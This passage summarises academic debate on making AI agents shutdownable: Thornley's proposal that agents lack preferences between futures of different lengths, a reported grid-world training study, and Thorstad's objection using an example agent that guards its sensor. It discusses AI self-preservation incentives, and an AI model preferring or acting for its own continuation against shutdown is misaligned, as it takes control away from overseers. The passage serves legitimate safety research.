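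Thornley proposes changing the agent's preferences and leaving its knowledge intact. The agent would have preferences only between futures of the same length, and would choose at random between futures of different lengths. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way while collecting coins in small grid worlds. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game, and showed almost no preference for longer games.

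Thorstad objects that longer futures are often better. If Cai could choose between 50 more actions and 100, this training would make it pick each half the time and gain 60 tiles on average instead of 80. It would still guard its sensor, because it would gain fewer tiles blind, however long it ran. But it would have no reason to use even one action to dodge an anvil that it knew would destroy it completely.
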